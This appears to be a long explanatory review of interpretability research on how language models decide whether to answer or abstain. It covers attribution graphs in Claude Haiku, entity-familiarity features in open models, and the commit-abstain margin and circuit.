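The Batkin results support the account well. All three changes should weaken the push to decline, and each made Haiku name a sport. Lindsey and colleagues call the choice of sport seemingly random, but it was chess every time, and chess was already the highest-ranked sport before they changed anything. Apparently the "can't answer" features had kept that guess from ranking first. Haiku had no fixed belief about Batkin's sport, though, since it had guessed pickleball without the conversation format.

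The size of the effect is clearer in logits, where the gap between two tokens is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Before any change, the logit for "I" was higher than the logit for "Chess" by ln(99.7/0.01), or about 9.2. With the known-entity features raised, "Chess" was higher by ln(51/9), or about 1.7. The intervention shifted the gap by roughly 11 in favor of "Chess".

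The Jordan results are less clear-cut. Raising the "can't answer" features made an apology the most likely opening, but "Basketball" kept a third of the probability. Suppressing the known-entity features mostly produced odd single words that suggest uncertainty, rather than Haiku's usual apology. One reason may be that the correct answer started so far ahead. Before the interventions, every token apart from "Basketball" and its lower-case form had a probability below 0.00001%, so the logit for "Basketball" was more than 16 above the logit for "I". The interventions promoted a refusal but left Jordan's specific features still raising the logit for "Basketball".

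Raising the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. According to the graph, these features activate the "can't answer" features, so raising them enough should have worked. At 20 times their normal level, "Basketball" still had a 99% probability, and the "can't answer" features reached only about 8% of their level in the Batkin prompt. Pushing harder broke the model before it produced a refusal. The researchers cite this as an example of a general weakness in their method, which is that a transcoder can learn to reproduce the MLPs' outputs by a different mechanism. Another possibility is that the connection is real but too weak to overcome the inhibition from Jordan's name, which was still in place. Either way, the only evidence from these experiments that unfamiliar names contribute to declining is that suppressing the "unknown name" features stopped Haiku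 from declining about Batkin.

Even the successful interventions needed multiples of 5 to 20, far beyond the activity in the original prompts. Smaller changes should have been enough if the graph had captured the whole mechanism, so the researchers conclude that they have found only part of it.

The measured effects of one feature on another also call for caution. When the researchers changed a group of features, they held the activity of the layers up to a chosen point at the altered values. This procedure guarantees that the effects of one feature on another within those layers match the graph. Depending on the layers involved, a fall in "can't answer" activity may therefore provide no evidence that the graph is right. For this reason, the researchers treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, and the table records the output.

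### A false answer without any intervention

The researchers also looked for a case in which the circuit fails without their intervention. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher who worked on the Haiku study, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one without checking.

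The Batson question produced much the same activity inside the model as the Batkin question. The "can't answer" features were active, with input from the conversation format and from two features that appear to represent unknown names. None of the known-entity features were active. The researchers then artificially raised the known-entity features. At 5 times their normal level, Haiku wrote that Batson was a researcher with several papers, but still declined to give a title. At 15 times, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", which it described as a well-known work about ethical decisions in business.

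The reply at 5 times the normal level shows a limit of measuring only the first token. Haiku no longer opened with an apology, but it still abstained a few words later. Kazei's steering of Qwen3-1.7B, described earlier, had the opposite result, producing replies that opened as abstentions and then gave an answer.

Several of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were also active in the Karpathy prompt, but more weakly. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features, both the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and at a multiple of −10 Haiku declined to name a paper.

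Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name activated known-entity features in Haiku, and that these switched off its tendency to decline even though it didn't have the answer to this particular question. On this account, Haiku then gave the most plausible paper title for someone who works on deep learning. That guess was sensible, and the mistake came earlier, when recognising the name was enough to stop Haiku from declining.

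Recognising a name is often a reasonable proxy for knowing about the person. The model has probably learned a good deal about someone who appears often in its training text, and anyone who recognises Michael Jordan's name probably knows his sport. Recognition is a less reliable guide when the question asks for something narrower than what made the person famous. The model can retrieve Karpathy's field from his name, but it may not have learned the title of a particular paper he wrote.

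The interventions support only part of this explanation. Suppressing the known-entity features made Haiku decline, which shows that they helped it answer. But suppressing the same features also disrupted its correct answer about Jordan, so the experiment would have had the same result if the features had been working properly and the error had come from another step, such as how Haiku retrieved the title.

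Some of Haiku's output points to the second possibility, that switching off the tendency to decline was right in this case and the error was the choice of title. In a fuller reply that the researchers print alongside these experiments, Haiku first lists Karpathy as a co-author of the ImageNet paper, then attributes the paper mainly to Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. It then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions" (2015), which Karpathy did co-write, so Haiku had learned at least one correct answer. The reply in which Haiku declined is also ambiguous. It credited Karpathy with many influential papers and included a question about which area the user meant, which is closer to asking for clarification than to admitting ignorance.

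Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, presents the explanation more confidently than the research paper, which reports only "some evidence" for it. The summary calls the error a "misfire" and states that misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't describe Karpathy, whose field Haiku clearly knew. A stronger test would keep the name the same and vary the question between facts about Karpathy that Haiku reliably knows and ones that it doesn't. If the known-entity features were equally active throughout, they would be responding only to the name.

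It is also unclear how much known-entity activity it takes to make Haiku answer. In the Batkin prompt, these features were active at 28% of their level in the Jordan prompt, and Haiku still declined with near certainty. They were also weak in the Karpathy prompt compared with the Jordan prompt, yet Haiku answered. Something besides their overall strength must affect the outcome, perhaps which individual features are active or how strongly other routes favour an answer.

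### What the graphs leave out

The researchers say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, which they call a biased sample. They claim only that the mechanisms exist in these examples, so "declining is Claude's default" generalises from a handful of short questions about people.

Two of the method's known weaknesses matter especially for confabulation, because models confabulate most about obscure people and topics. Even with 30 million features, the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for obscure things. When a prompt mentions something obscure, error nodes, which have no readable meaning, can dominate the graph. The Batkin example was manageable because the name is made of common parts and the interesting features concern names in general.

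The graphs are also better at explaining why a model did something than why it didn't, because they show only active features. When a model confabulates, the main question is why it failed to decline, and the explanation may lie in inactive features. The researchers found the entity circuit by comparing two almost identical prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. They say such pairs are generally inconvenient to find.

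The researchers had also not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and interpreting one graph can take a researcher more than an hour. These limits make it hard to check the account on the thousands of questions needed to show how often it holds.

The graphs also don't explain Haiku's attention patterns, which they take as given. The tokens of Jordan's name come before the position where Haiku starts its reply, so attention heads have to move information about him to that position. The graphs can show that this information arrived, but not why the heads attended to his name.

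A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap for the same model. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, which helps to determine how much the later position (*q*) draws from the earlier one (*k*):

*score = x<sub>q</sub> · W x<sub>k</sub>*

Here *x<sub>q</sub>* and *x<sub>k</sub>* are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and *W* is a table of learned weights. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each vector as a sum of features plus an error. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair of features, and the largest terms indicate which pairs caused the head to attend. This explains the score for one pair of positions, but how much a head attends to one position also depends on the scores of the others, and the method does not automatically identify which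 of those effects are important.

One of the worked examples bears on the Karpathy error, though none of them uses the Batkin or Jordan prompts. When Haiku is asked to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend when the colour fits the fruit and others when it doesn't. Haiku does not seem to work out the colour first and then compare. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for producing an answer and for checking one. The entity circuit acts before there is an answer to check. In the fuller Karpathy reply, the correction came only after Haiku had written the false title, so a checking mechanism may have produced it, but nobody has traced that part of the reply.

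### What later work adds

Anthropic does not appear to have published a repeat of these experiments on a newer Claude model. Its later work is less directly relevant to this account.

A small study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), again on Haiku, suggests that the features behind "I don't know" can reflect what a character would plausibly know, as well as what the model itself has learned. When a researcher told Haiku to be a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, it said that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. In the attribution graph, features for role-playing a child increased the activity of the route to "I don't know", and a feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributed. The hard-problem feature was inactive when the question was the square root of 25, which the "preschooler" answered.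 Raising that feature's activity made the "preschooler" more likely to decline this question too. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary, and this one rests largely on a single graph.

Newer models confabulate less. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic says hallucination is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. This behavioural result doesn't identify a cause. Sonnet 5 might know more facts, decline more readily, or be better at telling which facts it knows. Anthropic still uses attribution graphs on recent models, and lists them in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card among its tools for investigating that model's behaviour.

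Lindsey and colleagues were unsure whether the entity circuit reflects real self-knowledge or only a plausible guess based on who the question is about. They conjectured that more advanced models would show more sophisticated forms of self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this some indirect support. In its tests of whether Claude models have some awareness of their own internal states, the most capable models examined, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. Some older models tended to refuse the task, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better, so a habit of refusing can hide an ability. But detecting a change in its internal state is a different task for a model from knowing whether it has learned a paper's title.

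*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study that includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, introduces a method for listing the words a model is disposed to say at a given moment, even if it never says them. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the residual stream that on average makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later. The study compared a base model with its post-trained version and found that after post-training, the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appear while the model is still reading the user's message. This fits the idea that post-training ties certain responses to the assistant's role. In cases like the Karpathy question, the method could also show whether words for doubt are present while the model writes a false title.

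The closest structural parallel comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), in which researchers injected a concept, such as bread, into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The model answers "No" by default, and a set of "gate" features in later layers supports that answer. Features in earlier layers respond to the injected concept and suppress the gates, which allows the model to report the concept. When the researchers removed the earlier features, the gates became more active. As in Haiku, the default reply is negative, and evidence changes it by inhibiting the features that support it. This may be a common way for models to handle questions about themselves, though there are only two examples so far.

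A small experiment outside Anthropic tried the Batkin example on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that doubling the strength of features specific to Michael Jordan while the model processed Batkin's name raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. This is limited support because features specific to Jordan carry information about his sport, so the experiment may have given Batkin one of Jordan's attributes. In the Haiku experiment, by contrast, the researchers raised general known-entity features, and the model named a sport unrelated to Jordan.

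Not all assistants decline as readily as Haiku did when asked about Batkin. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Kazei found that Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 1.7%.

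## Known-entity and unknown-entity features in open models

Before the Claude study, researchers had found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in open models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave the first evidence that such features affect whether a model answers. The team worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Because anyone can download these models' weights, other teams have since tested the same features, and some of the original conclusions now look weaker.

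### Sorting names by what the model can answer

The researchers took 34,734 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. Wikidata lists attributes for each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a film's director and cast. They gave the base model sentences to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and compared its answers with the database. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

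These labels are rough, because a model can guess a film's genre from its title and may know a lot about a player without knowing any of the three attributes tested. The researchers acknowledge this and say they only needed a reasonable division.

They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to list the active features. For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

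*unknown-entity score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it*

A feature's unknown-entity score is the fraction of unknown names on which it is active minus the fraction of known names on which it is active. The known-entity score reverses the subtraction. A feature active on 60% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have an unknown-entity score of 0.55. Neither score reflects how strongly a feature is active.

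In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. To find features that work for any kind of entity, the researchers scored each feature on players, films, songs and cities, and ranked it by the lowest of its four scores. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top-ranked known-entity feature, in layer 13, is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The top-ranked unknown-entity feature, in layer 15, is active on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player), "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

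The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13.4% in Llama. The unknown-entity feature was active more often in all three models, as expected, but in Gemma 2 2B it was inactive on almost half of the titles. Some titles may have been familiar to the models as ordinary phrases.

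### Steering the chat model

To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. They added a feature's direction *d* to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

*new vector = old vector + α × d*

They set α between 400 and 550, which made the addition about twice as long as the vector it was added to. Without steering, the model declined some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them, whatever the type of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. As controls, they used ten randomly chosen features, added at the same layer and strength, to test whether any large addition would have the same effect.

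Steering with the known-entity feature had a smaller effect. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, and steering made it invent an answer, but the refusal rate across all the questions fell only slightly. In Llama it did not fall at all. The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that an unfamiliarity signal can cause abstention than that a familiarity signal can cause confabulation.

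The researchers also edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the chat model relies on something along that direction even without steering.

The effect of steering depends on its strength, α. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At an α of 200 it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 600 it again declined to answer.

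Ferrando and colleagues infer from these results that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism to create abstention. On this account, pretraining produces the signal that a name is unfamiliar, and fine-tuning connects it to the words of an abstention. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model with ordinary pretraining text, whereas developers train a model to decline mainly in post-training. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions adding examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. If fine-tuning had built a new detector for unfamiliar names, a direction found in the base model would probably not control the chat model's refusals. The experiments show that the chat model still responds to this direction, but they don't identify which connections fine-tuning changed.

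### How the features affect recall

In the standard account of recall, attention heads in the upper layers draw the answer from the last token of the subject's name. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2. They patched activity from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones and measured how far the output moved towards the known entity's answer. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 were important for all four types of entity. When the name was Kawhi Leonard, the layer-20 head promoted "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers".

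Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown names. The entity features may cause this difference, since they are part of the vector at the name, which helps determine the attention scores.

The researchers tested this by adding the unknown-entity direction at the last token of a known name. The heads then attended to the name less, so less stored information about the entity could reach the last position. Adding the known-entity direction at an unknown name made the heads attend to it more.

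They also compared these changes with the effects of ten random features on 100 prompts, this time with a much weaker push (an α of 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama). The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant.

| Feature added | Expected change in attention | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | Increase | 10 | 10 | 7 |
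| Unknown-entity | Decrease | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The exception is the highest-scoring unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B, which did not produce the effect. The next-best unknown-entity feature passed nine of the ten comparisons, so the effect is probably real in that model too.

An unknown-entity feature may therefore promote abstention in two ways, by raising the logits of words that open an abstention and by reducing the retrieval of facts that would compete with them. If a known-entity feature is active by mistake, as may have happened in Claude's false answer about Karpathy, the heads could attend strongly to a name the model has stored little about and pass on whatever is there, such as the person's field. But the steering experiment measured attention, not recall, so it didn't test whether the model failed to recall facts it had stored, or whether the loss of attention caused any of the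 refusals.

The features also had a slight effect when the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding the known-entity feature strengthened this tendency, and adding the unknown-entity feature to known names weakened it.

### Features that mark uncertainty

A model can recognise a name and still get the question wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They used Gemma 2B, an older chat model with 18 layers, and kept only the questions it tried to answer. This excluded players, because the model declined nearly every question about them. The researchers read the features in layer 13 at a token just before the answer, where information about the whole question may have gathered. They scored each feature by how much its average activity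 differed between right and wrong answers, relative to the variation within each group, and again chose the feature with the highest score on its weakest entity type.

The chosen feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text it activates on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". It also raises the logits of words related to the unknown. The model apparently uses the same feature for reports that a fact is unknown and for questions it is about to get wrong. But the feature's activation overlapped a lot between right and wrong answers, and the researchers did not steer with it, so they showed only that it is present before many errors.

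### Replications in other models and languages

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) provide evidence that doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. They asked the chat version of Llama 3 8B about real and invented things in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and legal matters. They then extracted a direction from the activity in layer 14, just before the answer, that separates the real things from the invented ones. A classifier trained only on celebrities was right 95.8% of the time on the other seven categories, but one trained only on medical questions was at chance. Steering along the celebrity direction reduced confabulation in the other categories, and moderate steering left most answers about real things intact. The unsteered model listed headaches and numbness as symptoms of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", an invented disease, while the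 steered model replied that the disease appeared to be fictional.

Other attempts to control abstention have failed. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found an entity-recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. The feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, not significantly different from the 0.887 of an ordinary probe. Steering with the feature did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced right answers from 8% to zero.

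*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of fake names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50-fold did not change how often the model refused. This may be partly because the feature is in layer 22, after the two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that fetch attributes, so changing it could not affect their output.

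The small Gemma 2 2B experiment described earlier, which transferred Michael Jordan's features to Michael Batkin's name, also included an Arabic version. At normal strength, Jordan's features raised the probability of the Arabic word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%. Doubling their strength lowered it to 5.2%, although doubling had worked in English. For the Eiffel Tower, the model's top Arabic answer was Dubai instead of Paris, and transferring the tower's features to an invented tower made Dubai a more likely answer for that tower too. Features specific to a familiar name can evidently carry false facts as well as true ones.

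The same experiment found no small set of features that recall depends on. Removing all 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not Batkin lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by 29. The experiment used the base model to complete sentences, so the result is evidence about recall but is little evidence about abstention.

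### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two Gemma 2 2B features to find out whether they matter without such strong steering. On 800 test entities, the features still separated known from unknown, with an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. Steering with the unknown-entity feature also still worked, raising abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. The original method of detecting refusals, which looks for stock phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%, because some replies contained such a phrase but went on to answer.

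Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to chosen values only at the last token of the name. Without intervention, the feature's activation never exceeded 31.7 on 400 new questions and was usually far lower.

| Change to the unknown-entity feature | Where | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering | Name to end of prompt | 33.0% | 79.0% |
| Set to 15.5, near the top of its normal range | Name only | 37.0% | 38.5% |
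| Set to 117.8, the level reached by steering | Name only | 37.0% | 49.0% |

A strong but natural signal of unfamiliarity at the name barely changed the model's behaviour. Even the extreme value had only about a quarter of the effect of the original steering, so most of that effect probably came from steering at later positions.

In a second test, Che and Li paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model abstained on the unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. If the unknown-entity feature accounted for this difference, copying its value from the unknown question into the known one should make the model abstain about as often as it does on unknown entities. Copying that value produced 12% of the difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value produced 5%. Copying values from the known question into the unknown one removed 7%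 of the difference for the unknown-entity feature and 20% for the known-entity feature. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Setting a separate refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the test can detect an effect. Broader directions for familiarity also did better than the single features. Che and Li built these by subtracting the average vector for known names from the average for unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction into questions about known entities produced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown entities eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying produced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. Llama may have other routes to abstention that compensate when one is missing.

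Che and Li may have found small effects because they changed only one position in one layer. The earlier edit, which sharply reduced refusals, removed the unknown-entity direction from Gemma's weights and so applied to every layer and position. Che and Li found the same contrast with their refusal direction. Removing it at one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The most plausible reading is that information about familiarity does affect whether Gemma abstains, but is spread over many features and positions. The two published features are good indicators of that information but carry only a small part of it.

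### How researchers choose features

A feature that separates two groups well may still have little effect on the output when someone changes it. Suppose two quantities inside a model always rise and fall together, but the output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a broader result in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Scores calculated from a model's activity on ordinary prompts generally cannot determine even the direction of an intervention's effect, because the intervention can change the model's activity in ways that those prompts never do.

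The proof covers any score of this kind, including the separation scores used to find the entity features. Guo and colleagues instead use the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in the feature would change the output. They compared it with predictions from a linear probe in four models, including Gemma 2 2B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted in 91–97% of cases whether the answer would become more or less likely, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the probe often predicted no change for features active at positions it did not read.

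Ferrando and colleagues ranked thousands of features by how well they separated the groups, then used steering to check only the top few. They may have missed features that separate the groups less cleanly but do more to make the model abstain. This may have happened in the 9B model, where the second-ranked unknown-entity feature reduced attention and the first barely did. Guo and colleagues did not test entity features, and the gradient became unreliable for very large pushes, such as those five times a feature's highest observed activity.

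### Knowledge, familiarity or frequency

The features could be tracking at least three things: whether the model knows facts about the entity, whether the name is familiar, or how often the name appeared in the training data. These are usually correlated. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model is more likely to recall a fact the more often it appears in the training text. Sorting entities by whether the model answers questions about them correctly therefore also largely sorts them by frequency.

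Ferrando and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the features only track how predictable a token is from the words before it, as "Men" is after "12 Angry". Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between the features' activity and the token's probability was at most 0.067. This counts against predictability as the whole explanation, but the test was not very sensitive, because in the Gemma models each feature was inactive on at least 99% of tokens. The result also doesn't rule out that the features track how often a name appears in the training data, since a common name can still be hard to predict in a particular sentence.

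Some cues to familiarity are available before the model does any processing. Galeone and colleagues distinguished real entities from fake ones with 83% accuracy using the length of the vector that represents the name's token at the input. That vector is the same in every sentence and contains no retrieved facts, so its length may reflect how often the token occurred in training.

The features were read at the entity's name, which also limits what they can represent. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify which fact is needed, so a feature read at the name cannot depend on whether the question will be about the director or the running time. At best, it indicates that the model knows something about the film. Ardoin and colleagues read the activity after the whole question instead. When they trained their classifier on questions that need no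 knowledge of the entity, such as the last letter of "Marie Curie", it was close to chance on their ordinary questions. This suggests that by the end of the question, the model's activity reflects what the question requires as well as whether the name is familiar.

Che and Li asked 500 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they used a common or a rare name for the same entity. For example, "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" refer to the same video game. The common name raised the known-entity feature's value and improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole vector from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered almost all of the improvement (10.6 points), but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it. The feature therefore responded to the more familiar name without carrying the information that made the answer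 more accurate.

The clearest separation of familiarity from knowledge comes from Bielik, a family of Polish models. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four of them, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. He measured how concentrated MLP neuron activity was before the model began to answer, rather than looking for individual features. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model. It separated famous names from real but obscure ones about equally well, so it was not just detecting odd spellings.

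The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but still invented achievements for them. Of 42 famous athletes, it described none correctly in all five sampled answers, and the larger models described 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard, the four models described 6, 16, 24 and 33 correctly. Predicting which answers about famous athletes would be right was much harder than recognising the athletes, and no measure predicted this consistently across the four models.

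Familiarity is therefore the best description of what these features track, though the evidence doesn't separate it from frequency. Separating the two would require a model with public training data, and names that appear equally often in that data but that the model has learned different amounts about. The Bielik results also show that a clear familiarity signal doesn't make a model abstain. Across 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the four models declined twice and hedged once.

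## When the signal to abstain is present but too weak

The Bielik models could tell a famous athlete from an invented one, but still described the invented one. A model may fail in this way because its tendency to abstain, though active, is weaker than its tendency to answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared the strength of the two tendencies in ten chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

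### The commit-abstain margin

Their measure uses the logits for the first token of the reply. They listed 17 tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know", and counted every other token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is then

*margin = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstaining tokens*

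The model's most probable first token begins an answer when the margin is positive and an abstention when it is negative. The sign matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time, and in most of the exceptions the model started with an answer and then reversed.

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the margin can also be written as a sum:

*margin = remainder + contributions of all attention heads and MLPs*

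To calculate a component's contribution, the researchers subtract the output weights of the top abstaining token from those of the top answering token, then take the dot product of the component's output with the resulting direction. Positive contributions favour answering and negative ones favour abstaining. The rest of the logit difference comes from the input vector and fixed biases. This method counts only direct effects on the logits, so it leaves out any effect an early MLP has by changing what a later attention head does.

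In the paper's main example, Qwen 3.5 4B answered an unanswerable question with a margin of +3.25, which means the top answering token was about 26 times (*e*^3.25) as probable as the top abstaining token. Late components pushed towards abstaining, but earlier ones had built up a larger push towards answering. The late components would have had to lower the margin by more than another 3.25 to make the model abstain.

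In a second example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It said yes, with a margin of +7.94. The MLP in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. The MLPs in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73, too little to cancel it. Without the layer-19 contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been about −0.3 and the model would have narrowly abstained.

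This example also shows a weakness in the data. The question counts as unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but "yes" is a reasonable reply to it. Some of the answers the researchers count as failures are probably not confabulations.

They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue need several documents, one of which is missing. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811 and a minimum of 0.640, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B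 to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. However, Qwen 3.5 9B also abstained on 45% of the questions it could have answered. The share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin averaged 39% on SQuAD 2.0 and 10% on MuSiQue.

### Finding the components that matter

To find out which components drive the decision, Nguyen and colleagues selected 72 to 87 candidate components in each model and gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

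They then continued the training in two runs. One run added a reward for closing gates, and the researchers called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed above 0.5 despite this reward. The other added a reward for opening gates, and they called a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed below 0.5 despite this reward. They discarded components whose gates followed the reward, and kept the rest only if at least eight of ten random starts gave the same label.

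The paper calls the remaining components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Across models, the circuit contains a median of 5.2% of the attention heads and MLPs, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B. The circuit's contributions alone give the margin the right sign 88.4% of the time.

Components that promote commitment tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. In the first 70% of the layers they are more numerous in every model, by 2.5 to 1 on average, although the ratio in Gemma 3 4B is only 1.2 to 1. The running total of contributions shows a similar order, rising for the first 80% of the layers whether the model goes on to abstain or to answer wrongly. The total then falls sharply below zero when the model abstains, but when it answers wrongly, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and then falls too little to produce an abstention.

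The running totals are the better evidence, because the labels don't say which way a component pushes. A gate responds to a difference:

*average contribution on answerable questions − average contribution on unanswerable questions*

Components with a positive difference tend to become "commitment-promoting", and those with a negative difference "abstention-promoting". In the paper's example, a component contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but counts as abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps separate the two kinds of question.

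### Removing and amplifying the components

Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often, although one might expect it to make them abstain more. Removing the abstention-promoting components also increased answering, but by less. The table gives averages over the ten models, each tested on 1,500 questions.

| Components removed | Switched to answering | Switched to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
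|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the commitment-promoting components keep the model able to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The fall in AUROC supports this, since removing the same number of random components lowered it by only 0.069. The labelling rule suggests how removing commitment-promoting components could also increase answering. A component that contributes −1 on answerable questions and −4 on unanswerable ones has a positive difference, so it would count as commitment-promoting even though it always pushes towards abstaining. Removing it would raise the margin, most of all on unanswerable questions.

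The models also vary widely around these averages. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini account for more than half of the switches to answering in the second row. In four of the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components caused more switches to abstaining than to answering.

Amplifying the components had effects closer to what their labels suggest. When the researchers tripled the output of the abstention-promoting components, the model wrongly answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but it also abstained on 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting components had the reverse effect.

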